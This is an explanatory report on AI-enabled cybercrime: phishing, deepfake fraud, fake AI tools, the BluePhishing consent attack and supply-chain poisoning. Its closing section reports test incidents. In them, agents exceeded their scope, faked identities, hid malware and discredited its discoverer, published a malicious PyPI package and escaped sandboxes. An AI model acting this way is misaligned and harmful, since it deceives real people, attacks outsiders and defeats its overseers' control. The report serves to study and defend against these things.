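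An attacker may not care which email is better, because the hand-written emails took about 29 minutes of skilled work per click and the automated ones cost about 30 cents. The university had warned its staff about a phishing exercise beforehand, so real attacks might succeed more often. On the other hand, it had set its spam filter to let the emails through. That probably mattered little, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on them.

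Neither experiment used a model from 2026. Current models could well write better emails than the models Czybik and colleagues used, but that study's results don't show how much better.

### What AI companies and police see

AI companies have reported how real criminals use their models. In August 2025, Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that used Claude and other models to help romance scammers write emotionally convincing messages. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that a job scam, probably run from Cambodia, had used ChatGPT to translate its recruitment messages into languages including Spanish and Swahili. Both cases fit the replying stage, where poor language skills used to hinder scammers.

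Google was more reserved in January 2025, concluding that state-backed groups were using Gemini to work faster, for example on research and translation, but had not gained new abilities from it. Models have improved a great deal since, so this conclusion describes an early period.

An AI company can read what criminals ask its own model, but it rarely learns whether the resulting messages reached anyone or brought in money. It also can't see what criminals do with models they run on their own computers. Email and security companies see the messages that arrive, but good writing doesn't prove that an AI wrote them.

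Cloned faces and voices leave clearer evidence, at least when the victim reports a loss. The best-known case occurred in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup. An employee received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer, and suspected phishing. After a video call with what looked like the CFO and other colleagues, the employee no longer doubted the request and transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in 15 payments. According to the Hong Kong police, the other people on the call were fakes.

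The first message had not convinced the employee, so the fake call probably did. Talking to the person, the usual advice for confirming an unusual request, did not protect the employee because the attackers had set up the call. Ringing the finance chief back on a known number would have been a better check. One large loss doesn't show how often such calls succeed, because companies have little reason to publicise failed attempts.

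### Fake AI products

Criminals also exploit people's interest in AI, whether or not they use AI themselves. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that imitate ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek or Claude. These campaigns reach people through phishing emails, malicious advertisements and manipulated search results, and lead to stolen credentials, financial fraud or malware.

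*Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* (Sultan, 2026) reports that fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads and setup guides stole company credentials and browser session data, which can let an attacker into an account without its password. In October 2026, ANY.RUN, a company that lets people open suspicious files in an isolated environment, linked 1,258 public analyses to fake AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Fake AI Attacks Spread Across US Companies* (2026). This count doesn't measure the number of victims, because several people may examine the same file and most victims never upload anything.

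Attackers impersonated Claude most often in a smaller set of cases from the security company Sophos. Help Net Security's *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware* reports that 30 of 38 incidents involved fake software and that Claude's name appeared in 26. In many, attackers used InstallFix, a variant of the ClickFix trick that takes the form of a polished installation guide. Developers are good targets because they install some genuine AI coding tools by pasting a command into a terminal.

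Some attackers put fake support instructions on the AI company's own website. In one campaign, they placed the instructions in real shared chats on Claude's site and used Google ads to lead people there, according to VPN Central's *Hackers abuse Claude.ai shared chats to spread ClickFix instructions and MacSync malware*. Securonix's *FakeAgent* describes a malicious page on the same domain that delivered a remote-control program to 29 organisations. People had viewed the page 7,100 times before Anthropic removed it.

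People in Dhamija and colleagues' experiment often failed to check the web address. Checking would not have helped here, because the address was genuine. A user would have to know that a shared chat can contain a stranger's text even though it appears under the company's name.

### BluePhishing: approving a stranger's agent

An attacker can also get into a company by tricking someone into approving a fake agent. The security company Proofpoint demonstrated this in November 2026 on Microsoft Entra, a service many organisations use to manage logins and permissions. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) notes that Entra handles agents much like ordinary applications, so attackers can abuse both in many of the same ways.

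Entra gives each agent an account of its own, called an agent identity. Developers create these from a template called a blueprint, which sets the agents' permissions. Antipov (2026), in *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, explains how the attack proceeds:

1. The attacker makes a blueprint in their own Microsoft cloud and sends the victim a link to Microsoft's real approval page.
2. The victim approves it. An administrator can grant access for the whole organisation, an ordinary employee only within their own permissions.
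3. Entra adds an object for the blueprint to the victim's organisation and automatically gives it the right to create agent identities there.
4. The attacker uses the blueprint's secret key to create an agent identity and obtains a token that grants access.

The attacker needs the organisation's identifier and the details of an employee to name as the person responsible for the agent, but not the victim's password. Proofpoint says attackers can find such identifiers without breaking in. One approval could lead to up to 250 agent identities.

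The new identities can inherit permissions from the blueprint. Microsoft says administrators can see the access an agent requires when they review a request. In Proofpoint's tests, however, Entra did not show inherited user permissions after approval, which would make it harder to find out what the agent can do. The victim's organisation could control the original approval but could not withdraw the blueprint's right to create identities.

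The "agent" in this attack is only an account with permissions. The attacker can operate it with an ordinary program, so the attack doesn't need a language model. AI matters because employees now expect requests to connect new assistants. Datadog's *CoPhish* (2025) describes an earlier method that used a real agent as the disguise. The attacker built the agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and its login button led to a request for access.

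Proofpoint has seen no real attacks using BluePhishing and informed Microsoft before publishing. Its experiment gained access to information about users and groups, so it doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do in a typical company. According to Antipov, Microsoft planned to let ordinary users create blueprints by default from November 2026, which could give attackers more opportunities. Proofpoint recommends restricting who may approve outside blueprints and watching the logs for new agent identities. The approval step is the best place to stop the attack. Stronger login methods would not help much, because the victim logs in to the real Microsoft site.

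### Has AI raised losses?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its 2025 figures. It received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. These made up about 2% of all 1,008,597 complaints and about 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses, which rose 26% from 2024.

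The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and $21,000 overall. This doesn't show that AI makes scams more profitable, because the AI-related complaints involved a different mix of fraud. Investment scams accounted for $632 million (71%) of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. They accounted for $8.6 billion (41%) of losses overall, and they tend to cause large losses with or without AI.

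Losses have grown by about $4.3 billion since 2024. As a rough comparison, even if none of the AI-related fraud would have happened without AI, it would explain only about a fifth of that increase. The recorded figure for AI-related fraud probably includes some victims who would have lost money to an ordinary scam anyway, but it probably also misses cases in which victims didn't notice the AI. Victims may later realize that a video was fake, but they usually can't tell that AI wrote a well-written email. The FBI says its AI figures could be too low.

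Sceptics can also question whether attackers could turn more stolen passwords into money. In 2012, the researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argued that a shortage of accounts through which to move money limited online bank fraud, and that thieves already had more stolen passwords than they could use. If that still holds, cheaper emails will produce more clicks and stolen passwords without a matching rise in losses. The cost calculation by Heiding and colleagues doesn't test this, because they assumed that the same share of clicks brings in money however many emails attackers send.

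The argument is weaker for scams in which victims send the money themselves, as in many investment and romance frauds. The scammer's main work in these is often weeks of conversation, which a model can take over. If AI has raised total losses, the increase should appear first in these scams. The FBI's figures are consistent with that, but one year of data can't show a trend.

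## How attackers use AI to poison software

An attacker who publishes a malicious package has to make it look trustworthy and keep scanners from detecting it. To poison an existing project, the attacker also needs a maintainer's trust or credentials. Language models can do much of this work, but it is often hard to tell from a finished attack whether the attacker used one.

### Convincing packages and malware that keeps changing

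Reviewers used to spot many malicious packages by their broken language, thin documentation or code copied from earlier malware. Generative AI removes many of these signs, according to *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, which AWS, Amazon's cloud company, published on 29 July 2026 and updated on 11 August. An attacker can now hide a backdoor in thousands of lines of well-commented code, with good documentation, a plausible change history and invented maintainers. AWS describes this as a general trend and does not name or count any AI-written packages.

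Attackers can also make malicious software look convincing by copying a real project. The attacker behind the fake Paperclip skills copied the entire genuine project. When Anthropic accidentally released Claude Code's source code in late March 2026, criminals took 24 hours to create fake GitHub repositories that used the leak as bait for credential-stealing malware, according to the security company Trend Micro. A model helps more when the attacker wants a new package with its own purpose, because there is no original to copy.

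Many scanners compare files with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. If a model renames, restructures and re-encrypts every copy, no single signature matches them all. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a Russian espionage group that automated this process with Claude. The group's agents checked whether security products detected its malware. If one did, they modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, then prepared the new version for use. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers could, in theory, get past new detections faster than defenders can write them. The group used this malware to spy on governments and drone makers, but an attacker could use the same process on a malicious package.

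Attackers can also evade scanners without AI. AWS has seen them split one attack across several packages, so that one holds encrypted data, another decrypts it and a third runs the result. Each package looks harmless when a scanner examines it alone. Other packages load a file that the attacker later replaces, as AIR did with its test skill.

Rewriting also has limits, because a credential stealer still has to read credentials and send them somewhere, however different its code looks. A scanner that runs the package and monitors its behaviour can catch this, unless the malware detects the test environment and stays inactive, which AWS reports is increasingly common.

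### False contributors

Maintainers are less suspicious of someone who has done good work for a long time. In the best-known case, an attacker spent more than two years contributing to XZ Utils, a compression tool used in most Linux systems, and became a maintainer before adding a backdoor. An engineer discovered the backdoor in March 2024. AWS also reports that some attackers publish a useful package and spend weeks or months fixing bugs and adding features before they misuse it. An AI agent could do such work in many projects at once, so one attacker might be able to keep up dozens of false identities.

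Some people get hired as developers under false identities. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to invent careers, prepare for interviews and then do the work. They seemed unable to write basic code without it. *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Amazon's count of such attempts had roughly doubled in a year and that applicants use AI to make false work histories harder to spot. These cases are suspected, and the count may have risen partly because Amazon got better at finding them. The operatives in Anthropic's report wanted salaries, but a developer hired under a false name can also have access to the employer's code.

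### The agent in Fedora's bug tracker

*AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), an article on the Linux news site LWN, describes how an account apparently controlled by an AI agent got a doubtful patch into Anaconda, the installer for Fedora and other versions of Linux, in May 2026. The account belonged to Nathan Giovannini, an occasional contributor since at least 2016. On 27 May, Adam Williamson of Fedora's testing team wrote to him and to the project's mailing lists about the account's "erratic" behaviour.

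The account had assigned dozens of bug reports to itself, although Giovannini did not maintain the affected packages. It had closed others with comments that repeated the original report or gave plausible but doubtful explanations. The Anaconda patch preserved a Linux kernel option that seemed unrelated to the installation failure it was supposed to fix. When the maintainer objected, whoever controlled the account replied with what Williamson considered model-written justifications, which "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

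This worked because a model can write another plausible reply in seconds, while a maintainer needs much longer to check it. The Anaconda team reverted the patch, but Borisov reports in *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* that two related changes had gone out in Anaconda 45.5 two days earlier.

It is still unclear who was responsible. Giovannini told Williamson that someone had stolen his credentials and that he had nothing to do with the AI. Williamson was not sure the messages came from Giovannini, because they did not read like his earlier ones and the GitHub account the sender gave as his own was an hour old. Giovannini may have told the truth, he may have run the agent himself, or an attacker may still have controlled his email and written the denial. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* treats the theft as fact, but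 Williamson could not tell which explanation was right. Nobody has identified the model or established how much a person directed it.

The purpose is also unknown. Williamson found nothing that looked outright malicious. He linked the same agent to a second GitHub account, which had proposed a change to a component that handles administrator privileges on the LXQt desktop. An attacker would want to control such a component, but an agent fixing bugs indiscriminately could also have proposed changing it. Martin Kolman, who works on Anaconda, said that preparation for a real attack like the one on XZ Utils might look very similar.

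### North Korean attacks and the axios maintainer

AWS attributes attacks on four npm packages to one North Korean group, known as Sapphire Sleet or BlueNoroff. The attacks involved typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk in September 2025, and axios in March 2026. Others had already linked the group to the axios attack, but the other three attributions were new. AWS has medium confidence in those three and bases them on reused code, similar installation scripts and traces of the servers that controlled the malware.

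The typo-crypto attack reached few users, and AWS thinks it was a rehearsal. The debug and chalk attack affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours, according to figures from Wiz that AWS cites. *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Microsoft has since linked the same group to an attack on Mastra, an open-source TypeScript framework.

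AWS's remarks about AI-written code concern attackers in general, and it does not claim that the group used AI in any of the four attacks. Readers can easily miss this in TechRadar's *Amazon flags a North Korean hacker group as being behind the surge*, which lists the attribution next to the warning about AI in its opening summary.

The lead maintainer of axios has described how the group deceived him, and *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes his account. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as a company's founder contacted him and invited him to a Slack workspace. The workspace had the company's branding, channels that shared LinkedIn posts, and profiles of supposed employees and other open-source maintainers.

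The attackers then arranged a Microsoft Teams meeting that several people seemed to be attending. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his system was out of date. He assumed it had to do with Teams and installed the update, which was a remote-control program. The attackers used it to obtain his npm credentials.

They published the first poisoned version of axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. Users noticed within about 40 minutes and opened issues to warn others, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete them. Another member of the project alerted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15. Axios is normally downloaded more than 100 million times a week, so even three hours gave the attackers access to many machines. Datadog's *axios npm supply chain compromise* judges the attack unrelated to TeamPCP's campaign against LiteLLM and other software in the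 same month.

Nobody has shown that the attackers used AI in the axios attack. The maintainer wrote that they had "cloned" the founder's likeness, which could mean a fake video or copied photographs. He compared their method to one that Google documented in a report on AI-assisted social engineering against the cryptocurrency industry. That comparison makes the use of AI plausible, but his account does not mention any. The attackers could have deceived him without AI by using copied branding, false profiles and a few accomplices on the call.

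### Stealing and sorting credentials with Claude

The evidence of AI use in credential theft is much better, because Anthropic can see what attackers ask Claude to do. Its 2025 report describes one criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month. He gave the agent a file of standing instructions with a cover story about authorised security tests. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected credentials and helped him move through the victims' networks. It also disguised his malware as Microsoft tools and sorted the stolen data for extortion demands, some of which exceeded $500,000.

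Malware can collect thousands of passwords from one group of victims, but most are for accounts of no interest to the thief, so they are often worth little until someone sorts them. Anthropic found a criminal on a Russian-language forum who used Claude to sort such collections by type of website and build a profile of each victim. An attacker could use the same method to find the few victims who can publish a popular package, although Anthropic described a different purpose.

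The 2026 report covers larger operations from December 2025 to August 2026, which used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. One suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that developers had left inside. He also collected stolen GitHub tokens. The keys and tokens gave him his first access in most of his confirmed breaches. He searched the apps with TruffleHog, a scanner that doesn't need a language model, so Claude may not have been essential to this part.

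AI seems to have mattered more after the break-in. In one case, attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work. The attackers also stole their victims' AI keys and used them to run further attacks, so the victims paid for the computing and appeared responsible for the activity.

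These criminals mainly wanted data to sell or use for extortion. But Anthropic says they extended their access partly by tampering with automated build jobs, so their methods could also be used to poison software.

Anthropic reports that the North Korean group behind a campaign of fake job interviews created four Claude accounts in October 2024. Anthropic suspects that the group wanted help with malicious npm packages, among other things. The company banned two of the accounts before the group had entered any prompts, and the group abandoned the other two.

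Anthropic selected its 2026 cases because they were notable, so they do not represent typical misuse.

### How reliably investigators can recognise AI

Investigators without access to a model's logs must rely on the code and text that attackers leave behind. Tidy code, long comments and fluent documentation may suggest that a model wrote them, but careful programmers produce them too. An attacker may have copied AI-written code from a legitimate project or told the model to write less neatly. In the Fedora case, AI use seemed likely from the style and number of the comments, but a person could have pasted them in from a chatbot.

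None of these reports measures how often investigators misjudge whether AI wrote a malicious package. The error rate depends partly on how common AI-written malware is. The table shows the results for 1,000 malicious packages, assuming that an investigator recognises 90% of the AI-written ones from their style and wrongly flags 10% of those written by people.

| Packages that AI really wrote | Correctly attributed to AI | Wrongly attributed to AI | Share of attributions that are wrong |
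|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

So the same investigator could be wrong about two-thirds of the packages they attribute to AI, or only a tenth. As AI-written code becomes more common, an attribution to AI is more likely to be correct, but investigators learn less about the attacker from it because honest developers use the same models.

The scale of a campaign is not good evidence that attackers used AI. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes attackers who automatically generated and published packages to earn cryptocurrency rewards. A simple script that fills in a template can do that. The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) reports another large campaign. Worms can also spread to hundreds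 of packages without an AI model.

### Which attacks would have worked without AI

The axios attack would probably have succeeded without AI. Even if the attackers used it, two weeks of effort by a few people is little work for access to such a popular package. The attacker in XZ Utils spent far more time on a single project. The espionage group with the self-rebuilding malware was also capable before it had Claude. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group that poisoned SolarWinds' software in 2020.

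The case that AI made a difference is stronger where one person did the work of many. Without AI, a skilled team could have broken into the 17 organisations, but a single criminal would have struggled to do so in a month. A person could also have argued with the Anaconda maintainer, but would have had little reason to spend hours on a patch of no obvious value while handling dozens of other bug reports.

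AI may therefore affect smaller projects the most. Few attackers would spend two weeks deceiving the maintainer of a package with a thousand users. If an agent can do most of that work for a few dollars, these maintainers become worthwhile targets. Much larger programs depend on some of their packages.

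## Agents that deceived people and published malware without being told to

In the summer of 2026, two organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked strangers without a criminal directing them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, caught an agent posing as several people to get malware into an open-source project. Anthropic found that an agent had published a malicious package on PyPI. Both agents ran on Claude Mythos 5, a model with restricted access.

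Both agents were taking capture-the-flag tests, in which an agent has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The testers had told the agents to hack something, but had not told them to deceive outsiders or publish malware on the open internet. Unlike in the Fedora case, full transcripts show that a model, not a person, did these things. Monitoring did not stop either agent before it reached outsiders.

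### A false contributor on GitHub

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs with seven models on two cyber ranges (simulated networks). Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of these runs took 19 actions that went beyond the task and were directed against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
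| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The institute had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools and show what a capable human attacker could do. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The instructions did not forbid social engineering or actions on the internet, because the institute had not thought a ban necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without breaking the rules.

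In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried the permitted routes and failed. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent then noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub, and searched GitHub for a project whose software that machine might be downloading. It picked a project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. If they had accepted the agent's code and the machine had installed their software, the agent would have had a way into the network.

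The agent got past GitHub's sign-up checks with a proxy service and Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It then opened a pull request containing hidden malware. To get the code approved, it researched the maintainers and invented several identities. The Record reports that fake accounts endorsed the pull request and that the agent emailed the developers under false names. The agent also sent people files and messages through a file-transfer service to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. It also planted prompt injections aimed at coding assistants.

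According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer of the project, myNetwork, that the pull request contained malware. The agent then called the malicious content an accident, rewrote the code's history to remove it, and used another fake account to discredit Demir. It also timed further endorsements to look independent and considered starting again under a new identity, but the maintainer refused the code.

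UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says that in several cases the outcome depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier. Like the XZ Utils attack, this one used false identities and pressure on a maintainer, but it took days instead of years.

The nine Mythos 5 runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found these messages and used what it had left behind. The count of nine may therefore overstate how often the model would start such an attack on its own.

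### A malicious package on PyPI

Anthropic disclosed its own case on 30 July and analysed it in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. The instructions told Mythos 5 to hack a fictional company in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment, which a partner company had built, left the internet open. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

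After about 30 actions, the agent reached the internet with credentials it had found during the exercise. It also read in a document that one of the fictional company's employees regularly installed a certain Python package. Nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, so the agent could publish malware under it. Anthropic thinks the test's designers may have intended the agent to solve the test by registering the name.

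The agent spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account, which required an email address. Email providers required a phone number, so the agent looked for cryptocurrency to buy one with and tried to use credentials for online payment services. It finally found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked and published three versions of the malicious package.

Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies, which automatically install new packages in isolated environments to check them. One of these systems leaked its credentials to the agent, which used them to enter a security vendor's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session timed out after nearly 1,900 actions, while the agent was preparing another malicious package.

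Early on, just before it tried to register, the agent wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a supply-chain attack and not acceptable. It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated and continued.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in this run. The agent disguised malware as a useful package, but it did not invent supporters or rewrite records as the agent on GitHub did. So the evidence that a model will deceive people at length without being told to comes mainly from the institute's test.

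### Rerunning the model with different evidence

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the model kept calling the internet a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs. Anthropic now faults the model for biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (continuing with a task even when this could cause harm).

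To test for biased reasoning, the company showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the attack, without the rest of the history, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly treated the results as real in only 1% of its steps. It had treated them as part of the simulation in 72% and had not considered whether they were real in 27%. Asking the copies directly may have made them consider a question they would otherwise have passed over, which could explain the 27% but not why the model treated so many results as simulated when it could recognise them as real.

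The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. That share fell to around 15% by action 250 and to near zero by the time it published the package, even though the model had gathered more evidence in the meantime that the internet it was using was real.

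Its answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. When it conceded some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the concession and said it was certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7% of cases.

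To test for recklessness, the researchers added signs of a genuine system, such as real certificate details, just as the model was about to commit to the upload, then let it continue. The share of runs in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, about as often as without the added signs.

When the researchers added a line saying plainly that the server was live on the public internet and not an imitation, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder to use only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of runs if it was the latest message, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. The model's own recent activity seems to have made the reminder less effective.

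*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment at the institute on the GitHub attack. A model can process only a limited amount of text, so in long tasks the harness regularly replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious pull request and inserted up to 16 additions suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the tool results, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

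After about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. These figures include runs in which the model only prepared an attack.

One line stopped the model in Anthropic's experiment, while 16 additions did not stop it in the institute's. This may be because the line was in the latest tool result and concerned the server the agent was about to use, whereas the additions were part of a long summary of an attack already under way. Anthropic's finding that reminders lose their effect within a few turns fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it by putting the same statement in both places.

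The researchers also collected 15 bad arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was fake. A common one was that the project contained a CLAUDE.md rule file, although many human developers have one too. Another was that no real exercise would allow an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain this well. All the arguments led to the conclusion that let the attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was to complete the task.

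Both investigations rely heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not reflect what caused its actions. Anthropic therefore also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions in which the model called its surroundings simulated, a tool produced text describing them as real. The company considers this only weak evidence of hidden doubt, because such tools can produce false descriptions.

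### How often other models did the same

Both organisations simulated these situations to measure how often different models would attack outsiders. Anthropic used capture-the-flag tasks that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 different scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, the last stage of the attack.

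| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 0% |

Mythos 5 had the highest rate in both tests. The rates depend heavily on the test, as the results for Opus 5 show. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, and the model that ran its test tried to provoke bad behaviour. Neither column is a forecast for ordinary use.

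The institute's 8% figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model reached its context limit before the test ended in 153 of 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Its targets were still outside the scope of its instructions.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of 0%, but for different reasons. When GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often, but greater capability would not remove Opus 5.5's reasons for stopping. Mythos 5 also mainly cited practical obstacles in the runs where it did not deliver malicious code. In one, it could not get an email account or pass GitHub's check for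 bots.

The institute also tested seven models on the edited summaries from the GitHub attack. Six often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never continued it. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

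Models also cross boundaries in work unrelated to hacking. Anthropic gave them programming and data tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. The older Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, trying to get out in 70% of runs. Mythos 5 tried in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests?

Newer Claude models attacked less often in both organisations' tests. The institute says its results cannot rule out that the models improved because they were aware of being tested, but it does not claim that this is the explanation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) overstates the difference when it describes a disagreement over whether improved training or awareness of being tested was the reason.

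A model may behave well because it recognises that researchers are testing its behaviour. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of such a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while recent Claude models mentioned it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues observed that models generally did not attack once they suspected a test. A low attack rate for a newer model could therefore mean that it respects limits everywhere, or only when it thinks researchers are checking.

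If a model recognises that its surroundings are simulated, it may consider everybody in the test fictional and attack more readily than it would in real life. Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had stated, correctly, that their environment was fake. A simulated test can therefore make a model look worse than it is if the model notices the simulation, or better than it is if the model also guesses the test's purpose.

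Some of Anthropic's evidence that training made a difference comes from replaying the transcript of the PyPI attack. Anthropic replayed it up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, then let different models take the next turn. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. The transcript came from the real internet, so it contained fewer artificial details than a simulated test. But one turn is a small sample of a model's behaviour, and in a replay of another incident Opus 5 almost never held back.

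The other evidence comes from how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. The company had prepared training tasks that a model cannot properly complete and that reward it only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on safety tests, but employees found it more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

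Later, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a broader set of such tasks. The retrained copy averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10 (most biased), compared with 4.1 for the released model. Because both models had the same starting point, this is good evidence that training affects the behaviour. It doesn't fully resolve the institute's concern, since the scores come from simulated scenarios and the extra training could also have made the model better at recognising simulations.

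### A flawed test or a misaligned model?

The incidents may have resulted from badly built tests or from a model that does not respect limits. A lot of evidence supports the first explanation. The institute gave agents with hacking skills an open internet connection and, in some runs, a task that was close to impossible. In Anthropic's case, the instructions contained a false statement about internet access, which gave the model a reason to treat any internet it found as simulated. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic recommends telling models not to use the internet instead of telling them that they have no access to it.

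Some agents also had no way to stop. In another incident from Anthropic's July disclosure, an unreleased research model broke into an outside system after its assigned target had shut down. When researchers reran the test and gave the model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used it in every run within four turns of losing its target. An early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during its own incident, but the command did not work.

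But faulty tests don't explain why the models behaved so differently. Mythos 5 went beyond the task in 21% of UK AISI's runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, and the other five models in none. The comparison is imperfect, because the faulty instructions may have affected some models more than others, and a weaker model may fail to attack anyone even if it tries. Still, the institute reports that agents attacked outsiders even in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

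An impossible task does not explain the deception either. It gives an agent a reason to try another approach, but not to invent supporters, pass off malware as an accident or discredit the student who found it. In the reruns, the model also continued after researchers had corrected its information. These results suggest that the model already had a fault, which the tests exposed.

The cause of that fault is less clear, but Anthropic suspects training tasks that a model can complete by cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks, and in simulations the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't establish that it did so in Mythos 5. Milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common during Mythos 5's training, and the company found no single cause.

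If the tests were mainly responsible, such attacks should be rare in ordinary use, but if the model was, they could occur whenever an agent with internet access gets stuck on a long task. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training and found only the four incidents it had already identified. That suggests attacks this severe are rare, but the evidence is weaker than the number of transcripts implies, because an agent in a sealed environment cannot attack outsiders. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

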